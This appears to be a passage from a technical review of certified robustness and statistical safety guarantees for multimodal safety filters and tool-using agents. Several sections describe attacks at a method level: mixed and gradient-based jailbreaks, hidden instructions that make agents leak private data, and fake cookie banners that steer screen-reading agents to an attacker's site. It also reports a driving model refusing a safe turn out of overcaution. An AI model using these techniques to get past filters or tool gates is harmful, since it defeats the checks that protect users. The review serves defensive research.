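| Total | 100% | 90% | 100% | 32% |

The majority vote fails, although each change was within its own certified limit.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a more abstract counterexample in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They show that the worst filter can't be described by separate rules for text and images, because it treats the same noisy image differently depending on the text. Their example uses two noisy texts, one as likely after the attack as before and the other much more likely. This is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1 both before and after the attack, so if one text becomes more likely, the other must become less likely. The example above avoids this problem, since A becomes four times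 less likely and B four times more likely, and it supports the same conclusion.

The two certificates can still be chained if the system always adds both kinds of noise. The text certificate lowers the guaranteed share from 90% to 60%, and the image certificate then lowers it from there to Φ(0.25 − 1), or 23%. The 23% figure is a valid bound for the combined change but looser than the true worst case of 32%.

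### Deriving the joint certificate

Delattre and colleagues compute the exact worst case by treating the noisy text and the noisy image as one object. The calculation has five steps:

1. Add token noise to the text and independent Gaussian noise to the image. Run the filter on many noisy copies and use the Clopper–Pearson bound to get a lower limit on p.
2. For each noisy pair, compute how many times as likely it is after the attack as before. Because the two noises are independent, this likelihood ratio is a product, γ = γ₁γ₂. The text part γ₁ is 0.25 for A and 4 for B in the toy example. If the attacker moves the image a distance r, and the noise has moved it a distance s in the same direction, the image part is γ₂ = exp(rs/σ² − r²/(2σ²)).
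3. Find the worst filter. As in the knapsack problem, it flags the pairs with the lowest ratios, up to a threshold t*. For a noisy text z, this means flagging every image with s ≤ r/2 + (σ²/r) ln(t*/γ₁(z)).
4. Choose t* so that the filter flags a share p of the original's noisy copies. If P(z) is the probability of the noisy text z before the attack, then

   Σ P(z) Φ(r/(2σ) + (σ/r) ln(t*/γ₁(z))) = p

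5. Compute the same filter's share of flags after the attack, where P′(z) is the new probability of z:

   V = Σ P′(z) Φ(r/(2σ) + (σ/r) ln(t*/γ₁(z)) − r/σ)

In the toy example, t* is about 2.5. The filter flags copies with A up to s = 2.80 and copies with B up to s = 0.03, which gives the percentages in the table.

Image noise makes the text calculation easier. With text alone, many noisy copies have exactly the same ratio, and the worst filter may have to flag only some of them, such as half of the copies with B. With image noise, exact ties have probability zero, so the left side of the equation in step 4 rises continuously from 0 to 1 as t* increases. Exactly one threshold therefore satisfies the equation, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

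The certificate must hold for every change of up to d tokens and a distance of up to ε. Delattre and colleagues prove that V never increases as r grows, so the verifier only has to check r = ε. With random swaps, the number of replaced tokens matters, but not which tokens they are, so one calculation covers all attacks with d replacements. The pair has a certificate if V stays above τ. (One passage in the paper's appendix states this last condition with the inequality reversed, but the main text has it right.)

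With masking, the sums reduce to a short formula:

V = β^d Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ), where q = (p − 1 + β^d)/β^d

Setting d = 0 gives the Gaussian bound from the previous section, and setting ε = 0 gives Chen and colleagues' text bound. The joint certificate is therefore as strong as the corresponding single-channel bound when only one channel changes.

The next table gives the largest image distance the formula can certify at 99% confidence, with σ = 1, β = 0.25 and τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, if the filter flags all 10,000 noisy copies. Random swaps give almost the same values.

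| Replaced tokens | Joint certificate | Chained certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 6 | none | none |

The joint analysis doubles the distance for one token and nearly triples it for three to five.

The theorem applies to any combination of discrete and continuous inputs, so it could also include audio. An image and a recording would form one long list of numbers, each with its own noise level. A change of 3σ in the image and 4σ in the sound would count as a single change of 5σ. Delattre and colleagues ran tests only on text with images and on a small classifier for census data.

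### Tests on a safety filter

In their main experiment, Delattre and colleagues certified LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that labels a text and an image together as safe or unsafe under a written policy. To build 400 interaction-only cases from the research dataset Hateful Memes, they discarded memes whose text was unsafe alone, used an image-editing model to remove the writing from the pictures, and kept the cases in which LLaVA-Guard labeled the picture alone safe but the pair unsafe.

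The attacker may append up to d tokens to the text and move the image a distance of up to ε. The table gives average certified limits with 10,000 noisy copies per case:

| Method | Image distance | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The two numbers in the last row don't form a single guarantee, because 3.76 is the average distance when the attacker may append only one token. In a separate test with β = 0.25, the average distance at each case's largest certified number of tokens was 3.21. The averages cover only the 100 cases in which the text or joint method could certify something. If the other 300 count as zero, the average text budget is about 0.8 tokens.

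At a distance of 0.5 and with three appended tokens, 38% of cases had a certificate with σ = 0.5, and 36% with σ = 1. With five or more tokens, almost none did, even when the image barely changed. This is because, with β = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, the text bound allows a certificate for five tokens only if the filter misses at most two copies.

If the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covers 0.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. Some of these cases shouldn't get a certificate at all, because replacing one word can change what the image and text mean together, as in a meme with the text "Look how many people love you".

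Results were similar on a second benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, where only 7.5% of 1,680 samples were interaction-only failures. For those, the average limits were 3.62 tokens and a distance of 3.37.

Computing all combinations of d and ε took about 500 seconds per case on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. Running LLaVA-Guard takes up nearly all of that time, and the joint calculation takes less than a second. A faster version takes 44 seconds but certifies less.

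Noise also makes the filter miss harmful pairs. With β = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, its accuracy on these unsafe pairs was 94% when the noise affected only the appended tokens, but 34% when it affected the whole text. The 94% figure applies only if the defender knows where the original text ends, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. Chen and colleagues avoid this assumption by leaving only the first ten tokens unchanged and adding noise to the rest. With that rule, LLaVA-Guard's accuracy would probably be between 34% and 94%.

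### What the tiny threshold does

Delattre and colleagues reuse Chen and colleagues' threshold of τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the smoothed filter classifies a pair as unsafe if LLaVA-Guard flags more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies, four flags are enough to establish with 99% confidence that the flag rate exceeds this threshold. In their conference slides, Delattre and colleagues explain smoothing as a majority vote, which is a very different rule.

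The threshold accounts for most of the certified distance. For image changes alone, the radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

With σ = 1, the second term contributes 3.9 regardless of the filter's output. The average radius of 3.99 must come from a noise level above 0.5, because 10,000 unanimous copies give at most 3.6 at σ = 0.5. If σ was 1, a pair flagged on only 53% of its noisy copies would get that radius, compared with 0.08 under a majority vote. At β = 0.25, a majority vote couldn't certify even one changed token, because the guaranteed share of flags is then at most about 25%.

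The appendix calls the low threshold conservative because the filter blocks a pair on very little evidence, which is right as a description of the blocking policy. It also says the low threshold requires the filter to be very confident about the original pair, but the 53% example shows that this is wrong for images. For text, the filter does need high confidence and must flag more than 98.4% of copies for three changed tokens, but this requirement comes from the text noise and would be true at any threshold.

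A low threshold is a lenient measure of robustness. An attack can reduce the share of noisy copies that are flagged from 100% to 0.005%, and the verdict still counts as unchanged under the certificate. In an attack experiment on 20 cases, LLaVA-Guard classified 74% of the noisy copies as safe after changes within the certified limits, so a majority vote would have failed in a typical case. The paper also describes the 74% as the share of successful attacks, but that would contradict the certificate.

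False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose LLaVA-Guard wrongly flags one in 1,000 noisy copies of a harmless pair. With 10,000 copies, about 99% of the time it would raise four or more flags, enough for the system to block the pair. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold for other filters, using harmless text without images. The joint study checked that image noise alone doesn't trigger the filter on its cases, but it reports no false-alarm rate for harmless pairs. That rate is needed to judge whether the certified filter is usable, because a filter that flags everything would have perfect certificates.

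The opposite error is also likely near the edge of the certified region, where LLaVA-Guard is guaranteed to flag only about one copy in 22,000. At that rate, a system that runs 10,000 copies gets no flags 63% of the time and four or more only 0.1% of the time. It would need 100,000 copies to get at least one flag with 99% probability, which would take over seven minutes per request at the fastest reported speed.

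For appended tokens, more text noise could let the system use a majority vote instead of the tiny threshold. With β close to 1, the noise replaces nearly every appended token, so the attacker's choice of tokens hardly matters. At β = 1, 41% of cases had certificates, for eight tokens and a distance of 4.57 on average with σ = 1. A majority vote would cut that distance to roughly 0.7. All the percentages in this test are multiples of one seventeenth, so it was probably small.

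Even with the low threshold, the certified image changes are small. A distance of 3.76 allows four black pixels to turn white, or every value in a 336-by-336-pixel image to change by less than two levels out of 255.

### Other multimodal certificates

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies a multimodal model by running it many times and taking the most common label. Each run uses only a small random subset of the elements in each channel, such as pixels or audio frames. An attacker who changes a few elements affects only the runs whose subsets contain them.

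Suppose an input has 576 image patches and 20 tokens, and each subset contains 29 patches and one token. If the attacker changes five patches and one token, a subset excludes all five patches with probability 0.77 and the changed token with probability 0.95, so it excludes everything the attacker changed with probability 0.73. The attack can therefore lower the top label's share and raise the runner-up's by at most 0.27 each. If the shares were 0.99 and 0.01 before the attack, the top label still wins. Unlike a distance certificate, this certificate covers any change to the five patches, including replacing them completely.

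Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on finding roads in camera and depth images and on recognising emotions from video and sound. In such tasks, evidence is spread over many elements, so a small subset is often enough. But if interaction-only harm depends on two particular words and two particular image patches, a random subset that keeps half of each channel contains all four only about 6% of the time.

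Delattre and colleagues report that this kind of subsampling certified none of 100 memes, but they don't seem to have used the same threshold for both methods. If they had, this result would mean that LLaVA-Guard flagged less than 0.0046% of the subsets for every meme. With half of each channel kept, it flagged 12% on average. The test probably used a majority vote for MMCert.

A lower threshold might not have helped much, though. When half of the elements are kept, the certificate can cover even one changed element only if over 50% of the subsets are flagged. When 5% are kept, over 5% must be flagged, but the average was 1.8%. A few memes might have passed, but MMCert seems poorly suited to this task.

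Delattre and colleagues also discuss two methods that give different kinds of guarantee. COMMIT (2025) certifies systems that combine several sensors against geometric transformations, rather than arbitrary changes to text and pixels. Knowledge Continuity (2024) measures how smoothly a model's predictions change with its internal representations. It gives a probabilistic guarantee over a distribution of inputs, so it can't rule out a particular attack within a stated budget.

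### Typed and drawn versions of one request

The joint certificate covers small changes around one text-image pair, but it doesn't show that a typed request and a picture of that request get the same verdict. Suppose a ten-token request arrives with a blank white image. To move the request into the image, an attacker has to delete all ten tokens and draw the words, which changes the image by a distance of about 55 in the earlier example. The joint certificates above cover changes to at most eight tokens and an image distance of at most about 7.

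Larger budgets wouldn't solve this. A certificate for deleting ten tokens and moving the image a distance of 55 also covers deleting the tokens without changing the image. The filter would then have to flag an empty text with a blank image, which is harmless. A filter that classifies this pair correctly therefore can't have a certificate of this kind that includes both forms of the request, however much noise or computation the verifier uses.

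## Statistical bounds on the difference between channels

A developer can measure how often the typed and drawn versions of a request get different verdicts, even though no smoothing certificate can cover both versions. With enough randomly chosen requests, the measurement gives an upper limit on that rate at a stated confidence level. This works for any model the developer can query, whatever its size or design. The guarantee is weaker than a certificate because it applies to the average over requests, not to each request.

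### Sampling pairs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a distribution over requests, such as a program that picks a harmful task, a wording and a language at random.
2. Draw n requests independently.
3. Render each request in every channel. For example, type it, draw it in a random permitted font and position, and read it aloud with a speech program.
4. Run the model on each version and let the judge label each answer.
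5. Count the requests whose versions get different verdicts.

A further version can split the request between text and image, so that the count includes some failures that occur only in combination.

Let d be the true disagreement rate between two versions. If d were 0.1%, 3,000 pairs in a row would all agree with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5%. A developer who sees no disagreement in 3,000 pairs can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that d is below 0.1%. In general, the limit after n agreeing pairs is about 3/n. If some pairs disagree, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives these limits:

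| Disagreements | Upper limit after 3,000 pairs | Pairs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.56% | about 17,000 |

Establishing an upper limit of one in a million on the disagreement rate takes about 3 million pairs without a single disagreement. Testing that many at ten pairs a second takes three and a half days, so computing time isn't the main obstacle. The model's true disagreement rate also has to be low enough for it to pass. A model with a true rate of one in ten million would pass 74% of the time, but a model with a rate of one in two million would pass only 22% of the time.

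The developer has to fix n in advance. Nazeri and colleagues point out that Clopper–Pearson limits jump as samples accumulate, so a developer may be tempted to stop when the limit is favorable. Suppose d is exactly 0.1%, and the developer tests 2,995 pairs, then adds 1,747 more if exactly one pair disagreed. The chance of wrongly certifying the model rises from 5% to 7.6%.

An upper bound on how often two channels disagree also limits the difference in their harm rates, because each extra harmful answer in one channel comes from a pair of answers that disagree.

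Testing the same requests in both channels is also more efficient than testing separate samples. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both channels, always to the same ones. The uncertainty in the difference is about 1.5 percentage points with 3,000 texts and 3,000 unrelated images, but 0.1 points with 3,000 text-image pairs.

### When a model disagrees with itself

A model that samples its answers can respond harmfully to an input in one run and safely in another. If a request has a 0.2 probability of getting a harmful answer in each of two channels, independent runs disagree 32% of the time even though the channels behave identically. The developer can switch off sampling, or use the same random numbers in both runs, as in recent work that *Compared to What?* (2026) cites.

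*Compared to What?* uses harmless rewordings as a baseline for tests with paired prompts, and the same baseline would help when comparing channels. If results differ between two typed wordings of a request in 2% of cases, and between typed and drawn versions in 3%, much of the difference between channels may have little to do with images.

Studies that compare channels have often used samples too small for a useful bound. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that reads images, on only 50 questions per task. The highest agreement they found between its text and image answers was 92%, on a set of maths problems. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 81% to 98%. The model solved no more than 40% of these problems in either form, so most of the agreement came from wrong answers.

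### Certificates over prompt distributions

Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Illinois have developed certificates of this kind for language models. *QuaCer-C* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) certifies how well models understand and use given knowledge. Its later version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), bounds the probability of a correct answer over distributions of questions in medicine and general knowledge, and reports that ordinary noise in the prompts caused failures.

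Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues come closest to comparing channels in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), which describes a method named LLMCert-B. It samples sets of prompts that differ only in one attribute, such as the gender of the person mentioned. A detector compares the answers for bias, and the Clopper–Pearson method bounds the probability that they are unbiased. Replacing gender with the channel and the bias detector with the safety verdict gives the paired test above.

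*Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, named the method QuaCer-B. That version called checking every input "futile", because some prompts will always produce bias, and argued for bounding a probability instead.

LLMCert-B adds the same random prefix to every prompt in a set. The prefix comes from one of three distributions:

- Random tokens: each token is equally likely at every position.
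- Mixed jailbreaks: the program inserts instructions from other known jailbreaks into a main one, then replaces some tokens at random.
- Changed embeddings: the program adds small random numbers to the embeddings of a known jailbreak.

*Lumos* is a programming language for specifications like these. Its version of the bias test draws 1,000 pairs and computes a bound at 95% confidence. If the detector found no bias in any of them, the certified rate of unbiased answers would be at least 99.6%. A Lumos program can also call outside tools that turn text into images or sound, so a test across channels should take only a few lines of code, though the paper doesn't include one.

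It does include what it describes as the first safety specifications for vision-language models in driving. A simulator draws a random road scene, and the model answers one yes-or-no question about it. The table gives the 95% limits on the rate of correct answers:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
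| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76–88% | 81–91% |

The paper gives the sample size as 200 but reports 83.2% accuracy for Qwen2-VL on right turns in clear weather, which no count out of 200 can produce. The limits fit 208 correct answers out of 250.

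The abstract reports safe answers at most 10% of the time for right turns in rain, but seems wrong to treat this as a safety failure. The correct answer to the right-turn question is always "yes", and in the published example Qwen2-VL advised against turning because of poor visibility, which is overcautious but hardly dangerous. LLaVA's results on stopping are more worrying, because in one published failure it called the road clear when there was a barrier ahead.

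### Exact bounds for each prompt

BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes bounds for a single prompt without random sampling. It keeps a tree of possible answers, starting from the empty answer. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved answer. If that answer is complete, the judge labels it. If not, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every next token and adds the longer answers to the tree.

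Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.85, the harmful ones 0.06, and the unresolved ones 0.09. The probability of an acceptable answer must then be between 0.85 and 0.94. If BEAVER next finds a harmful answer whose probability is 0.05, the upper limit falls to 0.89.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10%. On toxic language, BEAVER certified 93 prompts as risky for Qwen3-30B, while a method that samples whole answers certified four with the same budget. Each prompt took about two minutes.

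BEAVER was less successful at proving safety. In the test on insecure code, it certified no more than 59 of the 300 prompts as safe for any model and left 120 to 161 undecided. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long. The number of likely beginnings is much larger for longer answers, so more of the probability stays unresolved.

BEAVER's verdicts on sampled prompts can also be used to bound the share of risky prompts in a distribution. In the privacy test, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts that combined requests for email addresses with adversarial instructions. For every model, at least 42% of such prompts are risky, at 95% confidence. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the true share may be higher.

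Wadhwa and colleagues used only text prompts, but their method needs only next-token probabilities, which a vision-language model also computes. A developer could run it on the text and image versions of a request. If the probability of an acceptable answer were between 0.97 and 0.99 for the text and between 0.90 and 0.95 for the image, the gap for that pair would certainly be between 0.02 and 0.09. This would prove the bounded-gap property for one pair, which a single answer per channel can't do.

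*Lumos* combined the two approaches in ten privacy tests of 50 prompts each. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, BEAVER's lower and upper bounds on the probability of keeping an address private averaged 0.52 and 0.76. Sampling one answer per prompt with the model's default settings gave 0.94 to 0.99. BEAVER counts every answer the model could give at temperature 1, including those that the default settings make less likely or exclude. This difference is another reason to include the sampling settings in the property.

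### Attackers choose their inputs

A low average disagreement rate gives little protection against someone who chooses the input. Suppose a particular sticker in the corner of an image always makes the model comply. If the distribution includes that sticker in one image out of a billion, the disagreement rate can be far below one in a million, yet the attack works every time. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications describe average-case behaviour. Emde and colleagues propose a guarantee that also holds against adversarial prompts, but it covers a narrower property, that the model stays within its intended subject.

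Repeated attempts also help the attacker. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied this for AI agents that must complete several steps in order. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support that 1% bound for only ten attempts.

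They also show that a limit on the average success rate is not enough when attempts depend on each other. Suppose the model complies with everything in 1% of conversations and refuses everything in the rest. Each step of a two-step attack then succeeds 1% of the time. If the steps were independent, both would succeed in 0.01% of conversations, but here both succeed in 1%. Their certificate therefore assumes that the limit on each step holds after every possible history, which the tests don't check.

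The distribution behind a distribution-based certificate can include known attacks, as LLMCert-B's does with its mixed jailbreaks. *Lumos* can also describe an attacker who adapts. In one specification, the program asks a chain of related questions, moving closer to the harmful target when the model complies and further away when it refuses. The questions within a conversation depend on each other, but the conversations are independent, so the bound still holds for the share of conversations that end in harm.

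A bound on the difference between channels helps only if each family of attacks gets enough samples. If one family makes up 5% of the distribution, an overall limit of 0.1% allows a failure rate of 2% within that family. Testing each family separately is better. With ten families, testing about 5,300 pairs from each and finding no disagreements would give a limit of 0.1% for all ten at once, with 95% confidence.

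A random member of a family can also be much weaker than the best one. The random-token distribution can produce any jailbreak of the chosen length, including undiscovered ones, but with a vocabulary of 128,000, a particular 20-token jailbreak appears about once in 10^102 draws. In the earlier image example, random pixel changes moved the refusal score hundreds of times less than changes of the same size that followed the gradient.

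The developer can include an attacker's search in the distribution by drawing a request and a random starting image, then running a gradient attack for 500 steps. The bound then covers that attack at 500 steps, but not an attacker who runs 5,000 steps or uses a newer method. Including known attacks is therefore worthwhile against people who copy published jailbreaks, but it doesn't turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one.

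### Dependent samples, shared errors and updates

The limit of 3/n assumes independent pairs. Suppose a benchmark's 3,000 pairs are 30 rewordings each of 100 requests. If the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, the benchmark contains only 100 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%. *Lumos* also requires that its tools keep no memory between samples and don't change during the test. For example, a language model acting as judge must start a new session for each sample.

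Using one judge for both channels is sensible, because two judges could disagree for reasons unrelated to the model. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5-Nano to score both the image-text pairs and the text-only controls. But a single judge's errors can still hide a real difference between channels. If the model gives harmful answers only to drawn requests, and the judge misses all of them, the measured disagreement is zero.

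Random errors by the judge have the opposite effect. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently in each channel, a perfectly safe model still produces about 59 disagreements in 3,000 pairs. The developer can't certify a rate of 0.1% with such a judge unless people review the disagreements. People would also have to check a random sample of the pairs that agree to find the shared errors.

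The bound applies only to the model that produced the answers. New weights, a different system prompt or a change in how the service resizes images can all alter the disagreement rate, and a company may make these changes without telling its users. The test can be repeated with fresh requests after each change, but each repetition adds another chance of error. Over twelve monthly tests at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 46%. Keeping that chance below 5% over the year takes about 5,500 agreeing pairs a month instead of 3,000.

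## Designs that leave less to prove

The methods so far work with the model as it is. A developer can also change the system around the model so that a proof about one small part covers every type of input. The developer can convert images and sound into something simpler before they reach the model, or limit what the model's answers can cause.

### Turning every input into text

If a converter describes every image in words, and the language model receives only the user's text and that description, a proof that no text leads to a harmful answer would also cover every image. The proof would hold even if the converter were very inaccurate, because its output is still text. It would also cover audio if the model received only a speech recogniser's transcript.

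Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, propose a partial version named ECSO, in which the model works in four steps:

1. It answers the question with the image, as usual.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
3. Otherwise it describes the image, using the question as a guide to what matters.
4. It answers again from the question and the description, without the image.

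The idea for ECSO came from a test that paired harmful questions with harmless pictures. Four of five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture and nearly always without it. On pictures of harmful words, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 48% to 90%. (The paper prints the starting average as 31.7%, but its rows average 48.1%, which also fits the stated gain.) Part of the improvement probably comes from ECSO's last prompt, which tells the model to answer harmlessly and ethically. Without that instruction, the same model gave harmless answers to only 82% of plain text questions.

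ECSO doesn't allow the proof described above, because the image still reaches the model in step 1 and whether the user sees the answer depends on the model's own judgment. A strict version would always convert the image to text, but the proof would then need the text channel to be safe, and for current models it isn't. When Yeon and colleagues tested ECSO, it cut the success rate of an attack with pictures of text from 84% to 10%, but that of a text-only attack that fills a long prompt with examples only from 58% to 57%.

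Conversion also loses information. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a small object that disappears at low resolution and a speech recogniser that omits key words. Models then tend to replace the missing information with whatever their training makes likely. In Yeon and colleagues' tests, ECSO lowered accuracy on questions about low-quality photographs from 56% to 51%.

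When an image is converted to text, a missing detail can matter more for safety than a few points of accuracy. Suppose a user photographs two cleaning products and asks whether to mix them, and the description omits the word "bleach" on one label. The model may give an answer that would be harmless for the products described but is dangerous for the ones in the picture. A judge that sees the picture would flag the answer, but a proof about text wouldn't cover the error. The converter is usually a neural network too, so an attacker can alter pixels to change the description.

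Reading text from an image doesn't require a neural network if a known program drew the image. If the font has a fixed width and the text starts at a known pixel, a short program can compare each character's cell with pictures of the 95 printable ASCII characters. As long as those pictures all differ, the program provably recovers the exact text. The model then receives the same input whether the request was typed or drawn, so it treats the two consistently for every text drawn this way, and proving this requires no analysis of the model. But changing one pixel makes the exact match fail, and the system must then refuse the image or pass it to an ordinary image-to-text converter.

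### Images from a fixed alphabet

Some models turn images into tokens from a fixed list, much as a tokenizer does with text. An encoder produces a vector h for each position, and a second step replaces h with the nearest vector in a learned table called a codebook. If the codebook contained only the numbers 0 and 1, h = 0.3 would become 0 and h = 0.6 would become 1.

Encoding images as discrete tokens removes one of the obstacles described earlier, that patch vectors can lie far from every row of the token table. With a codebook of 4,096 entries and 32 tokens per image, the language model can receive only about 4 × 10^115 different images. A proof over all token sequences would cover every one of them without any analysis of the encoder. But it would fail, like the proof over a region of embedding space, because the sequences include every jailbreak.

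The codebook is more useful for certifying small changes to one image. If a verifier can prove that every h stays closest to the same codebook entry, the tokens don't change, so neither does anything the language model computes from them. The verifier can then ignore the language model, which is by far the largest part. The condition is also simple. The entry e_k stays closest as long as, for every other entry e_j,

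2h·(e_j − e_k) < |e_j|² − |e_k|²

This is linear in h, and the example needs 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 such comparisons. Bounding h is the hard part because the encoder is usually a convolutional network or a transformer. The encoder certificates from smoothing don't help much here, because they limit the angle of one averaged vector but don't determine which entry is closest at each position.

For ordinary encoders, the condition also seems to be false at common perturbation budgets. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked two of them and then retrained the encoders on attacked images. The table gives average accuracy, with the attack limited to the stated change in each pixel value:

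| Tokenizer and tasks | Encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, classification | Original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok, classification | Retrained | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| TiTok, classification and retrieval | Original | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| TiTok, classification and retrieval | Retrained | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% |

Retraining helped a lot, but these figures come from particular attacks, and a stronger one could lower them. An attacker also doesn't need the language model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues made a model write a chosen caption by altering one image until its tokens resembled another image's tokens.

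Chameleon, a family of models from Meta, turns all its inputs into tokens. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) still found images that made Chameleon give harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. They replaced the tokenizer with a smooth approximation while searching for these images.

### A gate between the model and its tools

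Many models now act as agents, which means they call tools that send messages, change records or move money. A small program can check each call before it reaches the tool. Take a banking assistant with one payment tool, pay(recipient, amount), and this rule:

- The recipient is on the customer's list of saved payees.
- The amount is above zero.
- The amount plus today's earlier payments is at most £100.

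The gate blocks everything else. It keeps a running total s, which starts each day at zero, and adds every payment to s before sending it. To prove that no more than £100 leaves the account in a day, one checks that s is at most £100 at the start and that no allowed payment can push it above £100. The gate must also reject negative amounts, because a call to pay −£50 could lower s without returning any money. If the gate updated s only after the bank confirmed a payment, two payments of £60 sent at the same moment could both go through.

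This is joint safety with a very simple judge, which counts an output as harmful if a forbidden payment reaches the bank. The proof does not depend on the text, the image or the model, so it also covers sound and video. Unlike the statistical bounds in the previous section, it still holds if the model's weights change.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind built in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The gate allows a call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement is met, no rule forbids it and no check lacks the data it needs. Rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. The proof shows that the running code allows a call exactly when the written rules do.

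The rules for retail, airline and telecom support take up 583 lines. Agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid without the gate, and none with it. Agents completed 70.9% of tasks when the gate told them which rule they had broken and 72.7% without a gate, a difference that could be due to chance.

On a second benchmark, which tests agents against injected instructions, the results depended heavily on the gate's rules. The gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the rules let agents read records but not change them. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changing records, the gate cut attack success from 55.1% to 2.4% and did not reduce success on harmless tasks.

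The proof assumes that every consequential call passes through the gate and that the gate reads the true state of the accounts. It also can't show that the rules are the right ones. In this study, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based gate, likewise states that its rules are a policy a computer can execute and don't prove that the policy is complete.

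### Where a value came from

A permission list alone can be too crude. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An instruction hidden in a document can cause the agent to send out private data in a message that looks ordinary.

Capability-based designs label every value with its source and with who may read it. The best known is CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material and returns values such as a name or an address. An interpreter runs the plan and checks the labels at each tool call. For example, it changes a password only if the new password came from a trusted source. Hidden text in a web page can alter a value, but it can't alter the label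 or add a step to the plan.

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, while *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it starts. It turns the plan into a finite set of states and searches them for a violation. In one example, the plan reads a chat channel, asks the second model for Bob's email address and sends a message there. The search finds a state in which the recipient comes from untrusted text, so the system rejects the plan. This method covers 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for the benchmark tasks. Most of the others depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a file at that moment.

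Trusted input is harder to identify when a model has several input channels. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but a speech recogniser may transcribe a spoken request wrongly, and a screenshot the user uploads may contain someone else's words. The £100 limit holds in either case, but a rule that depends on what the user asked for holds only if the system has interpreted the request correctly.

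### Agents that read the screen

Some agents work by looking at screenshots and clicking, so every web page is an image input. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. The planner never receives the screenshots. It writes the whole plan in advance, with a branch for each situation that might come up, such as a cookie banner or a failed login. These plans contain about 40 branches on average, compared with four for CaMeL's text-based tasks.

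The design guarantees that the agent only takes steps from the plan. It kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and improved some small open models. But the plan still branches on a vision-language model's description of the screen. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Altering the pixels of an advertisement had a similar effect. A gate on clicks can't stop these attacks, which they call branch steering, because the same click can close a banner or confirm a payment.

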